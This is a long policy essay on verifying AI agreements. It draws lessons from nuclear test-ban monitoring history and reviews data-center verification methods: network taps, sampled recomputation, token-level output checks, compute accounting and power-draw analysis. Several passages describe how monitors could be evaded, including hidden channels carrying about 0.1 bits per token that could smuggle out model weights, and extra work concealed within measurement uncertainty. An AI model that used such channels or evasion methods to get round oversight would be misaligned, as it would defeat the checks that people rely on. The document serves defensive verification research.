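Governments have already taken crude measures. According to Fortune (2026), the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few rules or explanations. The Institute for Progress says that New York has paused permits for the largest new data centers and that 14 states are considering statewide moratoriums.

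These examples support the claim that frightened or angry governments impose broad restrictions, but they are weaker evidence that better verification would have prevented those restrictions. Officials restricted the models because of what the models could do if released, and a device that showed how Anthropic used its chips would not have changed that. The Institute for Progress itself says that stronger cyber defenses could have made the restrictions on Mythos unnecessary. Many people who oppose a data center near their homes object to its effects on the neighborhood, which chip monitors would not reduce.

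### Whether preparation takes the place of action

A politician who funds a research program can claim to have acted on AI risk, and may then feel less pressure to do anything harder. Some critics had this complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies whose leaders signed it, "They could just stop." Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the statement made the danger sound like something ordinary security measures could handle. His criticism appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post on the blog thezvi, alongside comments from signatories. One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that the capacity to coordinate might never be needed but that building it was urgent.

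Others are asking for immediate action. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the leading companies to begin coordinating their pace themselves. They think coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

If preparation displaces action, the loss should be counted as a cost of preparing. Suppose a domestic safety law would be worth $10 billion, and a verification program made it 3 percentage points less likely to pass. The expected loss would be $300 million, as much as the program's budget. Nobody has measured whether such displacement happens. Preparation could also make action more likely, since officials who have seen a working system may find a real limit easier to imagine.

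A lack of verification tools is not a good reason to avoid regulating AI at home. The Institute for Progress says the United States may be able to enforce domestic limits today through the threat of legal action, without new technology, although this could leave American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Kokotajlo now favors regulating at home first and then inviting China to match it. One way to keep preparation from becoming a delaying tactic is to commit in advance to a specified limit that takes effect automatically when a specified warning sign appears. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules of this kind. The Institute for Progress proposes a weaker plan, in which crossing a threshold would lead the government to consider moving resources, but neither the government nor the companies would commit to anything beforehand.

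This vagueness suits the industry. A company that supports verification research pays little now, appears responsible, and may gain influence over the equipment that will later monitor it. The Next Web reports a common suspicion that large companies want safety rules to keep out smaller competitors, but notes that nobody has proved this motive. Bullock (2026) gives a more open reason for companies to help, which is that if the public suddenly demands regulation, they would rather face a government that can regulate competently and narrowly.

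An argument can serve a company's interests and still be right, but those interests affect who should run the work. A regulator or a rival government will have little reason to trust a monitor that AI companies designed and tested alone, so public money and outside testers would make the monitor more valuable and reduce the conflict of interest.

### Gains that need no treaty

Some of the tools are useful even without a treaty, which is the strongest reply to someone who expects none. If those other uses are worth B, early spending pays when qV + B is greater than K. With K at $300 million, q at 0.1 and B at $200 million, the deal would need to be worth only $1 billion. With B above $300 million, the tools would pay for themselves even if no window ever opened.

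Perhaps the clearest gain from preparing early is in export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries because it cannot be sure how buyers there will use them. These restrictions block harmless uses as well as military ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that if an exporter could verify how chips were being used, the government could replace some of these bans with narrower conditions, and American companies could sell more. The Institute for Progress supports a bill that would require chips to report their location, which could expose smuggling and make exports to friendly countries safer.

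Companies could also use verification in agreements with one another. The Institute for Progress gives the example of a promise not to train models on certain data about making viruses more dangerous. Each company might accept this limit if its competitors did, but would not want to show them its training data. A tool that confirmed the data was absent, and revealed nothing else, would make the promise credible. The coordination that the state lawmakers want would face the same problem on a larger scale, and would probably also run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

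Domestic regulators would gain less, because they already have courts, subpoenas and the power to fine. Their main benefit would be less intrusive checking, since a regulator that could use a company's chips to confirm its claims about a training run would have less need to send staff to read its code. Customers already buy some of the underlying features. Baker and colleagues note that certain security functions are common in AI chips because they protect customers from hackers.

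These side benefits vary widely between tools. A chip that can prove what software it is running has a commercial market, but a sensor that American and Chinese engineers have both taken apart and approved has almost no use without a deal between their governments. The same is true of a corps of inspectors trained to work in each other's data centers. Private buyers will tend to pay for the parts that are useful anyway, so public or charitable money would do the most good on the parts that only a treaty needs. For those parts, B is close to zero, and the case again depends on q and V.

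The US government could instead spend the $300 million in the illustration on almost four years of the early-warning system for new diseases that the Institute for Progress recommends, which would cost $80 million a year. With V at $10 billion, the verification tools would return a little more than $3 on average for each dollar spent. That is a good return, but a program that returned $5 should come first if there were not enough money for both. Winter and Bullock's argument for nearly unlimited spending does not help with this choice, because it applies equally to every measure that might make transformative AI go better.

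Skilled people may be scarcer than money. The Institute for Progress says that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. The field is so small that a modest grant could pay for basic experiments nobody has tried. But 50 people could not spend $300 million well in a year, and some of the engineers they would need to recruit could probably be protecting AI models from theft instead.

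## What happened when verification was built before an arms control treaty

Funding verification tools early makes most sense if having them can change what governments later agree to. Amodo believes that nuclear history proves this, and credits verification technology with "extraordinary international coordination." It names two Cold War projects as models for AI, one American and the other run jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union. Nuclear testing is a good case for checking the claim, because scientists spent almost forty years learning to detect underground explosions while governments' interest in banning them rose and fell. If tools bring about treaties, agreement should have followed technical progress, whereas if politics decides, the tools should have gone unused until leaders wanted them.

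### Project Vela and the missed ban on underground tests

In September 1957, the United States set off the first underground nuclear explosion that released no radioactive debris. From far away, the only sign of such a test is the shaking of the ground, which can look like a small earthquake. The following summer, American, Soviet and British experts met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could check a complete ban on testing. They had data from just one underground explosion when they recommended about 170 monitoring posts around the world, which they expected to identify 90 percent of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT).

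At first, research made a ban look harder to verify. After more American tests in October 1958, US seismologists concluded that the proposed network would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity might shake the ground up to 300 times less. In March 1959, a government panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on better seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years on test explosions. The field had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national funding, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996).

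The Defense Department started the research program, called Project Vela, that September. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts the project's spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or roughly $2 billion today. The money paid for experiments, large groups of linked seismometers, and a network of about 125 stations with standard instruments, mostly outside the United States.

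Useful results came within three years. Seismologists had thought that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, the magnitude they then expected a 19- or 20-kiloton test to produce. Better data lowered the estimate to 40, and they expected to be able to identify all but 10 to 15 of those. With fewer suspicious events to investigate, American negotiators could ask for fewer inspections on Soviet soil. They reduced their demand from about 20 a year to between 8 and 10, and then, according to Daley, to seven by early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than three.

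The two sides never closed that gap. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground. It contained no verification measures, because each government assumed it could detect the banned tests with its own equipment.

This case supports building early more than any other here. The American, Soviet and British leaders all apparently favored a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Richards and Zavales think that doubts about seismology did much to prevent one. Those doubts were exaggerated. In 1959, an Air Force seismologist told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Relative to the waves they send through the earth's interior, earthquakes send much stronger waves along its surface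 than explosions do. Seismologists worked out how to use this difference in the 1960s, too late to help the negotiators.

An earlier start might have saved the complete ban, but it might not have been enough. Before 1957, seismologists had no contained underground explosion to study. A complete ban also had too little support in Congress for the Senate to approve it, even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

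By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963. NORSAR, an American-financed station in Norway, recorded every test, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo, though researchers could confirm this only after the Cold War, when they checked its records against American and Soviet test lists. But governments did not return to a complete test ban just because they could now verify one. They held talks in the late 1970s without success and began negotiating again only in 1994. In the three decades after the talks of the early 1960s, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

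### Who decides what is accurate enough

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists could easily detect explosions this large, but measuring their yield was harder. American methods were accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that if the Soviet Union tested a 150-kiloton bomb, 95 percent of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

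The Nixon and Ford administrations thought this was good enough, reasoning that a series of oversized tests would eventually be detected and that a single undetected test would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration considered the same margin of error unacceptable. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) shows that its officials also misdescribed the error. They told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. In fact, a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. It was just as likely to measure above 600, so a country planning to cheat could not count on the error to hide the violation.

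Seismologists already knew how to reduce the error in their estimates of Soviet tests. The hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion elsewhere can look larger than a Nevada test of the same size. In 1965, a formula based on Nevada tests put an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. To correct for this at Soviet sites, seismologists needed the true size of some Soviet tests. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after both sides had ratified it. The United States held off ratifying, partly because senators doubted the measurements. Until 1988, it therefore lacked the data that would have improved them.

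Combining several kinds of seismic wave would also have reduced the error. If n methods have independent errors, each with a factor of K, their combined error factor is K^(1/√n), so three methods with a factor of two would have a combined factor of about 1.5. But the US government kept quoting a factor of two. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it also used a correction for the Soviet site that was only about half as large as the data suggested. The small correction made some tests near the limit look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" cheating.

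Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that no instrument can determine what counts as "adequate" verification. As Daley explains her argument, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, because detectors have limits, cheating has drawbacks, and engineers can measure false alarm rates. Political leaders then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. The choice between three inspections and seven in 1963 was such a judgment.

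Opponents of a treaty can exploit the uncertainty that remains. Latter's cavity method was sound in theory, so critics of a test ban could cite it as proof that the Soviet Union would get away with cheating. Supporters could reply that the method would be very hard to carry out. When the United States tried to test it, it planned to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for a tiny 0.1-kiloton explosion. By 1965, it had spent more than that and had not started work on the cavity.

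The threshold treaty is strong evidence for Gallagher's view, because different presidents reached opposite conclusions from the same stated accuracy. The talks before 1963 support it less, since better earthquake data led American negotiators to ask for fewer inspections. Better measurements can reassure a government that wants a deal but fears cheating, though a government that doesn't want the deal can keep raising its standard.

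Van der Vink and Paine think the Reagan and Bush administrations used verification as an excuse to keep testing nuclear weapons. Paine was not a neutral judge of their motives, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that was trying to prove that a test ban could be verified. But both administrations said openly that further limits on testing were not in the national interest.

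### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On May 28, 1986, NRDC made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. They wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, a report on the project, says American researchers set up the first station near the Soviet site, outside Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, on July 9, six weeks after the agreement. NRDC expected the first year to cost $2.4 million. The permanent instruments, in holes 300 feet deep, would be able to detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons of TNT.

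The US government was less welcoming than the Soviet one. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the US government would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The Soviet side declined these conditions.

The project still came closer than any of the others to creating political will. On August 8, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. It had never passed a binding moratorium on testing. NRDC says its project led to the vote, though it has an interest in saying so. Congress dropped the measure in negotiations between the House and the Senate, days before Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland.

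By NRDC's own account, the project impressed some moderate members because it suggested that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Moscow's willingness to let foreigners install seismometers beside a secret test site mattered more to them than the quality of the instruments. That willingness came from a political change that had already begun. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined.

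Without such a change, even a modest monitoring project could fail. During talks on a complete nuclear test ban in 1979, the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. But after Soviet forces entered Afghanistan, the United States tightened its controls on technology exports and decided it could not supply the equipment.

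### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan's administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and they calculated the explosion's power from the wave's speed. At a summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to try their measuring methods on each other's tests. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on September 14.

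The Senate unanimously approved the threshold treaty two years later, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates its ratification to December 11, 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists' cooperation with making this possible. It also attributes the experiment to the thaw in relations after Gorbachev came to power.

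The measurements are unlikely to have persuaded anyone. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported a measurement of 140 kilotons from Soviet seismic instruments, a kind that American officials had dismissed as unreliable. The State Department nevertheless said the test had complied with the treaty, and the American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. Earlier in the decade, the United States had treated uncertain readings of Soviet tests as evidence of cheating, but now that both governments wanted to finish the treaty, a reading above the limit caused no dispute. On the day of the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective (Reagan Library, 1988).

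The experiment probably sped up ratification. The United States would not ratify the treaty without a new measuring method, and a joint trial was a fairly quick way to meet that condition. But the condition had a weak technical basis. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the new method, CORRTEX, would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurements. Ratification also changed little about testing, since both countries said they had already been keeping to the limit.

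CORRTEX could not verify a complete test ban, because engineers had to know about an explosion in advance and dig a hole beside it. A Pentagon official who had just left the Reagan administration said some people in government saw this as an advantage, because they hoped that the longer both sides worked on CORRTEX, the longer they could resist pressure for a complete ban. If he was right, CORRTEX helped complete a weak treaty but also delayed a stronger one.

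### Twenty years of the Group of Scientific Experts

Another group of scientists spent those years preparing to verify a complete ban. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces this work to an inconclusive 1973 meeting of experts in Geneva. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left convinced that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. In July 1976, the main international disarmament forum in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to specify a global monitoring network.

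Dahlman later chaired the Group and describes its work in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013). The Group's members met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people in their home countries built stations and analyzed data. By 1978, the Group had settled on a design with more than 50 seismic stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centers to process it. It then held three global trials, mainly using natural earthquakes.

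| Trial | Participants | What the Group tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Sending basic measurements, mostly over weather services' communication lines, to centers in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | About as many as in 1984 | Adding full digital recordings, faster links and a fourth center in Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 133 stations; 60 countries took part | Running a network with a single center in Washington, as a prototype for a treaty's own system |

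When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, they based its monitoring system on the 1978 design. The treaty's organization in Vienna later used the Group's software and employed many of its experts.

The demand for the treaty came from the end of the Cold War and a series of pauses in testing, not from the Group. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) says there was "little or no political appetite" for a treaty when the Group began work. VERTIC, a British organization that specializes in verification, credits the Group with keeping the idea alive by giving Cold War rivals something they could discuss. The pauses came later. Gorbachev announced one in October 1991, France followed in April 1992, and Congress imposed one on the United States that autumn.

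The Group probably shortened the negotiations. From 1958 to 1963, diplomats had argued about how many stations to build and what they could detect, often without much data. The negotiators who began in 1994 had a tested design and finished in less than three years. But relations were also much better by then, so the Group's work does not explain all the difference.

For political reasons, the Group could work only on seismic detection. The negotiators also included sensors for low-frequency sound and radioactive gases in the treaty's monitoring system, though Dahlman says both technologies were in their infancy. Governments that wanted the treaty were willing to include tools that engineers would have to finish later. They might also have accepted a less developed seismic system, although the tested one gave them a working model to copy.

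Twenty years of preparation did not resolve the political disagreement over the test ban treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* notes that the United States was the first country to sign the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has yet to enter into force. The treaty's organization kept building the monitoring system anyway. In July 2025, its secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries (CTBTO, 2025).

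### Tools that no treaty has used

Preparation seems more effective than it is if we look only at projects that were followed by a treaty. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency sought to confirm that material removed from nuclear weapons programs stayed out of them, without letting inspectors learn how the weapons worked. AI inspectors face a problem close to this one. The initiative produced methods and a model agreement, but the two governments never put them into practice.

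Britain and Norway later worked together on how to verify that a country had dismantled a warhead. As Dahlman explains, inspectors must be able to confirm that the work was done as agreed without learning about weapons technology. The two countries studied "managed access", which controls what visitors can see and do, and worked on information barriers, devices that take a sensitive measurement but show only whether the object passed. No treaty has used their work to verify the dismantling of warheads.

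A future treaty could still use the results of these projects. But the projects show that governments may agree on how to check a promise and then never make it. In December 2016, 175 states voted at the United Nations for a resolution to study the verification of nuclear disarmament, and none voted against. Participants at VERTIC workshops the next year thought verification was probably something every state could support. A government can support verification without giving up any weapons, so its support is weak evidence that it would disarm. Support for AI verification research may be equally weak evidence that a government would accept limits on AI.

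In all these cases, verification tools did more to shape agreements than to make governments want them. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the tools seem to have had little effect on q, the chance that a political window opens, and more on V, the value of what governments can agree on while it is open. The limited test ban treaty of 1963 shows that the effect on V could be large. Leaders wanted a ban, but the treaty covered only the tests they could already detect. A complete ban might have prevented many of the underground tests that followed.

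The six nuclear projects offer little support for expecting AI verification tools to produce a treaty by themselves. Six cases are too few to settle the question, though, and the House vote of 1986 suggests that a visible demonstration can sometimes change minds. Amodo's claim is more convincing if "enabled" means that the tools helped governments that already wanted to cooperate.

### What would be different for AI

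The fastest of these projects relied on long preparation. NRDC set up its first station six weeks after signing an agreement, and the Joint Verification Experiment took nine months from the summit to the second explosion. By then, governments had funded research on detecting and measuring nuclear tests for more than 25 years. AI verification has no comparable body of tested methods, so a sudden improvement in US-China relations would not be enough to produce a working system in months.

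AI is also changing much faster than bombs did. Underground explosions shook the ground in 1996 in much the same way as in 1957, so the Group of Scientific Experts could keep its 1978 design and replace the communications and computers as better ones appeared. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that pace, task length would grow about tenfold in the two years the Group took to produce its first design. Daley, who would like an AI counterpart to the Group, thinks it would need short cycles of testing and revision instead of a two-decade process.

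Seismologists could also practice without the Soviet Union's permission, because every Soviet test sent seismic waves to stations in other countries. Richards and Zavales find that monitoring improved most while scientists were tracking real underground tests after 1963. A computation in a Chinese data center sends no such signal abroad. Engineers can practice on American data centers, but this will not show how well their tools perform against a government trying to defeat them.

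The standard for adequate verification may also have to be stricter for AI. Nixon and Ford could tolerate a large measurement error because one oversized test would not change the military balance. A single forbidden training run could matter much more if it produced a model that its owner could copy and use immediately. Daley points out that inspectors who discovered such a run only afterward would provide information but no warning. Leaders might therefore have good reason to demand more certainty, but it will be hard to tell this caution from an excuse to avoid a deal.

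Finally, private companies own most of what AI inspectors would need to see. The American and Soviet governments controlled their own test sites, so Reagan and Gorbachev could let foreign scientists in. An AI treaty would also depend on AI labs, cloud providers and chipmakers, which have different secrets to protect. Biological weapons may be a closer parallel, because the equipment that makes them can also make vaccines or beer. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected one proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. Daley says negotiations on an inspection system for the ban failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefense and export controls.

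Private ownership, however, could make early testing easier. An AI company could let outside engineers test their equipment in its data centers without waiting for a treaty, much as NRDC acted before the US government was ready. But NRDC needed the Soviet government's consent to work in Kazakhstan, and Washington could still keep Soviet scientists away from the sites in Nevada. An American company that wanted Chinese engineers to test a monitor in its data center would probably need Washington's permission, and the engineers would need Beijing's.

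## Monitoring equipment that can be added to existing data centers

Unlike a nuclear test, an AI data center sends no signal that other countries can detect from abroad, so inspectors need instruments inside it or on the cables leading into it. Companies have already filled many data centers with chips, so engineers have looked for retrofits, which governments could add to existing chips and data centers without waiting for new chips designed for verification.

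Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a basic design. The operator of a data center declares what its chips have done. Inspectors attach devices that record evidence of the work, then check the declarations on a separate cluster of computers that lets very little data out. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The design covers only data centers that inspectors know about, so intelligence agencies and officials who track chip sales would still have to find any secret ones.

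### Network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting network taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world to copy all data going in and out.

The device turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string of characters that does not reveal the data, so inspectors can keep the hashes without seeing the data itself. The operator keeps the data. Later, inspectors can pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to the trusted cluster. If the operator has changed its records in the meantime, the altered data will produce a different hash.

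The device could be a spying tool, or the operator could rig it. To address this, the design uses passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical cable and give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so the two sides never have to trust the same processor. The device also overwrites fields where an operator could hide messages, and it releases data on a fixed schedule so that the timing carries as little information as possible. Both sides contribute to any random numbers it needs.

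Taps at the edge of a data center cannot show what happens inside. An operator could run a forbidden job and leave the results in the building, or get them out by a route other than the monitored cables. Cankaya and colleagues assume that separate physical monitoring would close those routes, and they put no limit on hidden messages going in. Taps between the chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. They also list showing from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work as an unsolved problem.

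Engineers have also not yet built the full edge device. A software simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other teams have filtered traffic at the higher speed with specialized hardware, so closing this gap looks like ordinary engineering work. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

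### Re-running a sample of the work

A hash shows that an operator has not changed its records, but the records could have been false from the start. Recomputation tests for this by re-running some of the declared work on trusted machines and comparing the results.

Suppose an operator divides its declared work into 100,000 segments, of which 300 are false. Inspectors choose 1 percent of the segments at random after the operator hands over its hashes. Each false segment has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 300 are left out is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of re-running at least one false segment.

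An operator with only 10 false segments would escape detection about 90 percent of the time. Sampling therefore works best against large violations spread over many segments, such as a big training run. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1 percent of its records, almost regardless of how many records there are.

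These figures assume that re-runs are always accurate. If they missed one false segment in five, the 95 percent would fall to 91 percent. False alarms could be a bigger nuisance. Inspectors in the example would re-run 1,000 segments, of which about three would be false. If re-runs wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest segments, they would also produce about ten false alarms, and the inspectors would need a way to tell these from real violations.

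A 1 percent sample needs roughly 1 percent of the computing power, or 100 chips for a data center with 10,000. Securing these chips would be much harder than buying them, because the trusted cluster would hold samples of the operator's models, code and customer data, and each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order". The Berkeley workshop also identified moving secrets into such a facility and guarding it as a key difficulty.

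### Allowing for small numerical differences

Comparing the results is hard because an AI model can give different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers off as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling. If two candidates for the next word are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers.

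Cryptographers can avoid the comparison by having a computer produce a mathematical proof that it ran a given model. At the speeds Karvonen and colleagues cite, generating the proof for a single answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 41 days.

The DiFR method runs the operator's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks it token by token. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, but if the operator and the copy use the same random numbers, they should nearly always choose the same token. In its developers' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. Where a token differs, DiFR measures how much higher the copy scored its own choice than the operator's. A small gap is probably due to rounding, while a pattern of large gaps suggests that the operator ran something else. Reading a finished answer is three to five times as fast as writing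 it, so the check takes less computing time than the original work.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, running on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips. They generated about a million tokens for each setup and measured detection at false-alarm rates of up to 1 percent. When the operator substituted a heavily compressed version of the model, 300 tokens were enough to detect it almost perfectly. Detecting a subtler change, in which only the model's working memory was compressed, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second method, which compares condensed records of the model's internal calculations, could detect the compressed model from two tokens, but the operator has to save those records as the model runs.

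On the largest model, the basic method could not reliably catch the two smallest changes when it also had to tolerate the differences between A100s and H200s. It did catch them when the trusted copy ran on the same chips and software as the operator's. A trusted cluster should therefore contain the types of chip it is checking, which gives both governments more equipment to vet. The tests mostly simulated companies that make mistakes or cut corners. A state could instead design its code and data to pass a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes among the unsolved problems.

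Tolerating small differences also lets an operator hide a message by choosing among the answers that inspectors would accept. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel can carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer, but the channel is by far the largest leak they find in their design. Software that gives exactly the same result every time would close it. DeepSeek has released such software for one of its leading models, apparently with little loss of speed, so inspectors may eventually be able to insist on an exact match.

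Inspectors can check training in a similar way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The company saves snapshots of the training along with hashes. An auditor confirms that the saved data match the hashes, then re-runs small blocks of the training inside a protected part of a processor and compares the results with the company's records.

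### Accounting for the chips' time

Even if every declared segment is genuine, the same chips might also have done undeclared work. Verifiers can check for this with compute accounting, which compares the total time the declared work needed with the time the chips had available.

A data center with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days (10,000 × 90 × 24). If the declared work accounts for 95 percent of them, 1.08 million chip-hours are unexplained. If each chip can do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that is enough time for about 1.6 × 10^24 operations (1.08 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14).

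How much unexplained time is acceptable depends on the treaty. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) gives the example of a US order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, that made developers report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. In the unexplained time, the chips could perform less than 2 percent of that many operations, so an operator hiding work at this rate would need about 16 years to reach the threshold. But if a treaty capped training at 10^24 operations, the operator could break the cap in less than two months. To rule this out over the full 90 days, inspectors would have to explain about 97 percent of the chips' time.

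The gap also grows with the size of the data center, while a treaty's threshold is fixed. With a million chips, the same 5 percent would be enough for 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds even the American threshold.

Honest operators would have gaps too. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta had roughly one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 chip-hours, according to figures that Cankaya and colleagues use. At that rate, the data center in the example would have about 430 interruptions in 90 days. If each stopped all 10,000 chips for 15 minutes, the interruptions alone would take up about 5 percent of the 90 days.

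A power meter could confirm that the chips were idle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an idle A100 at 63 to 96 watts, and a busy one can draw about 370 watts. It is much harder to tell from power draw how many operations a busy chip is doing, because the energy per operation varies. On the same A100, it varied by a factor of about 25, mostly because of the number format. Even among 16-bit numbers, a common format, it varied by a factor of two depending on the data.

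An operator can hide extra work within this uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the maximum amount of hidden work that a perfect meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared number format. The table applies their results to the 10,000 chips, assuming each has a capacity of 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

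| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out | Operations over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw and the declared number format | Between 41% and 116% of capacity | 1.3–3.6 × 10^25 |
| They have re-run the declared work and know the chips' clock speed | Up to 34% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads tested | Up to 7.1% | 2.2 × 10^24 |
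| The chips were warm and in use throughout | Up to 5.9% | 1.8 × 10^24 |

The 41 percent figure comes from a test in which a cheating run used the same energy as an honest one. The 116 percent figure is a theoretical upper limit. It can exceed 100 because hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. This limit overstates what a cheater could do, because the lowest-energy operations it allows for are multiplications by zero, which accomplish nothing.

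Even the last row is slightly worse than the 5 percent gap in the example. It also depends on confirming the chip's clock speed, which inspectors have no deployable way to do. Without that confirmation, re-running the declared work barely improves on the first row. Kimpson and colleagues also tested only A100s, one at a time, and do not yet have a version of the calculation for a whole data center. On present evidence, power meters can support but not replace an account based on taps and re-running.

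It is also hard to judge how long declared work should have taken. An operator could exaggerate the time a job needed and use the surplus for something else. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop models that predict how efficiently a given cluster could run a given job and how much power it should draw.

### Telling training from inference by power draw

If a treaty allowed inference but restricted training, inspectors could also use power data to tell which one the chips were doing. In training, a model processes a batch of data, works backward through its errors and then updates its weights. Inference involves only the first step. When thousands of chips train a model together, they also alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls.

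In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify work this way if a state was trying to hide it. Several teams have since tried. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around a single chip's power cables and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson used the same type of chip but trained his program only on examples of the declared work, so that it would flag anything else.

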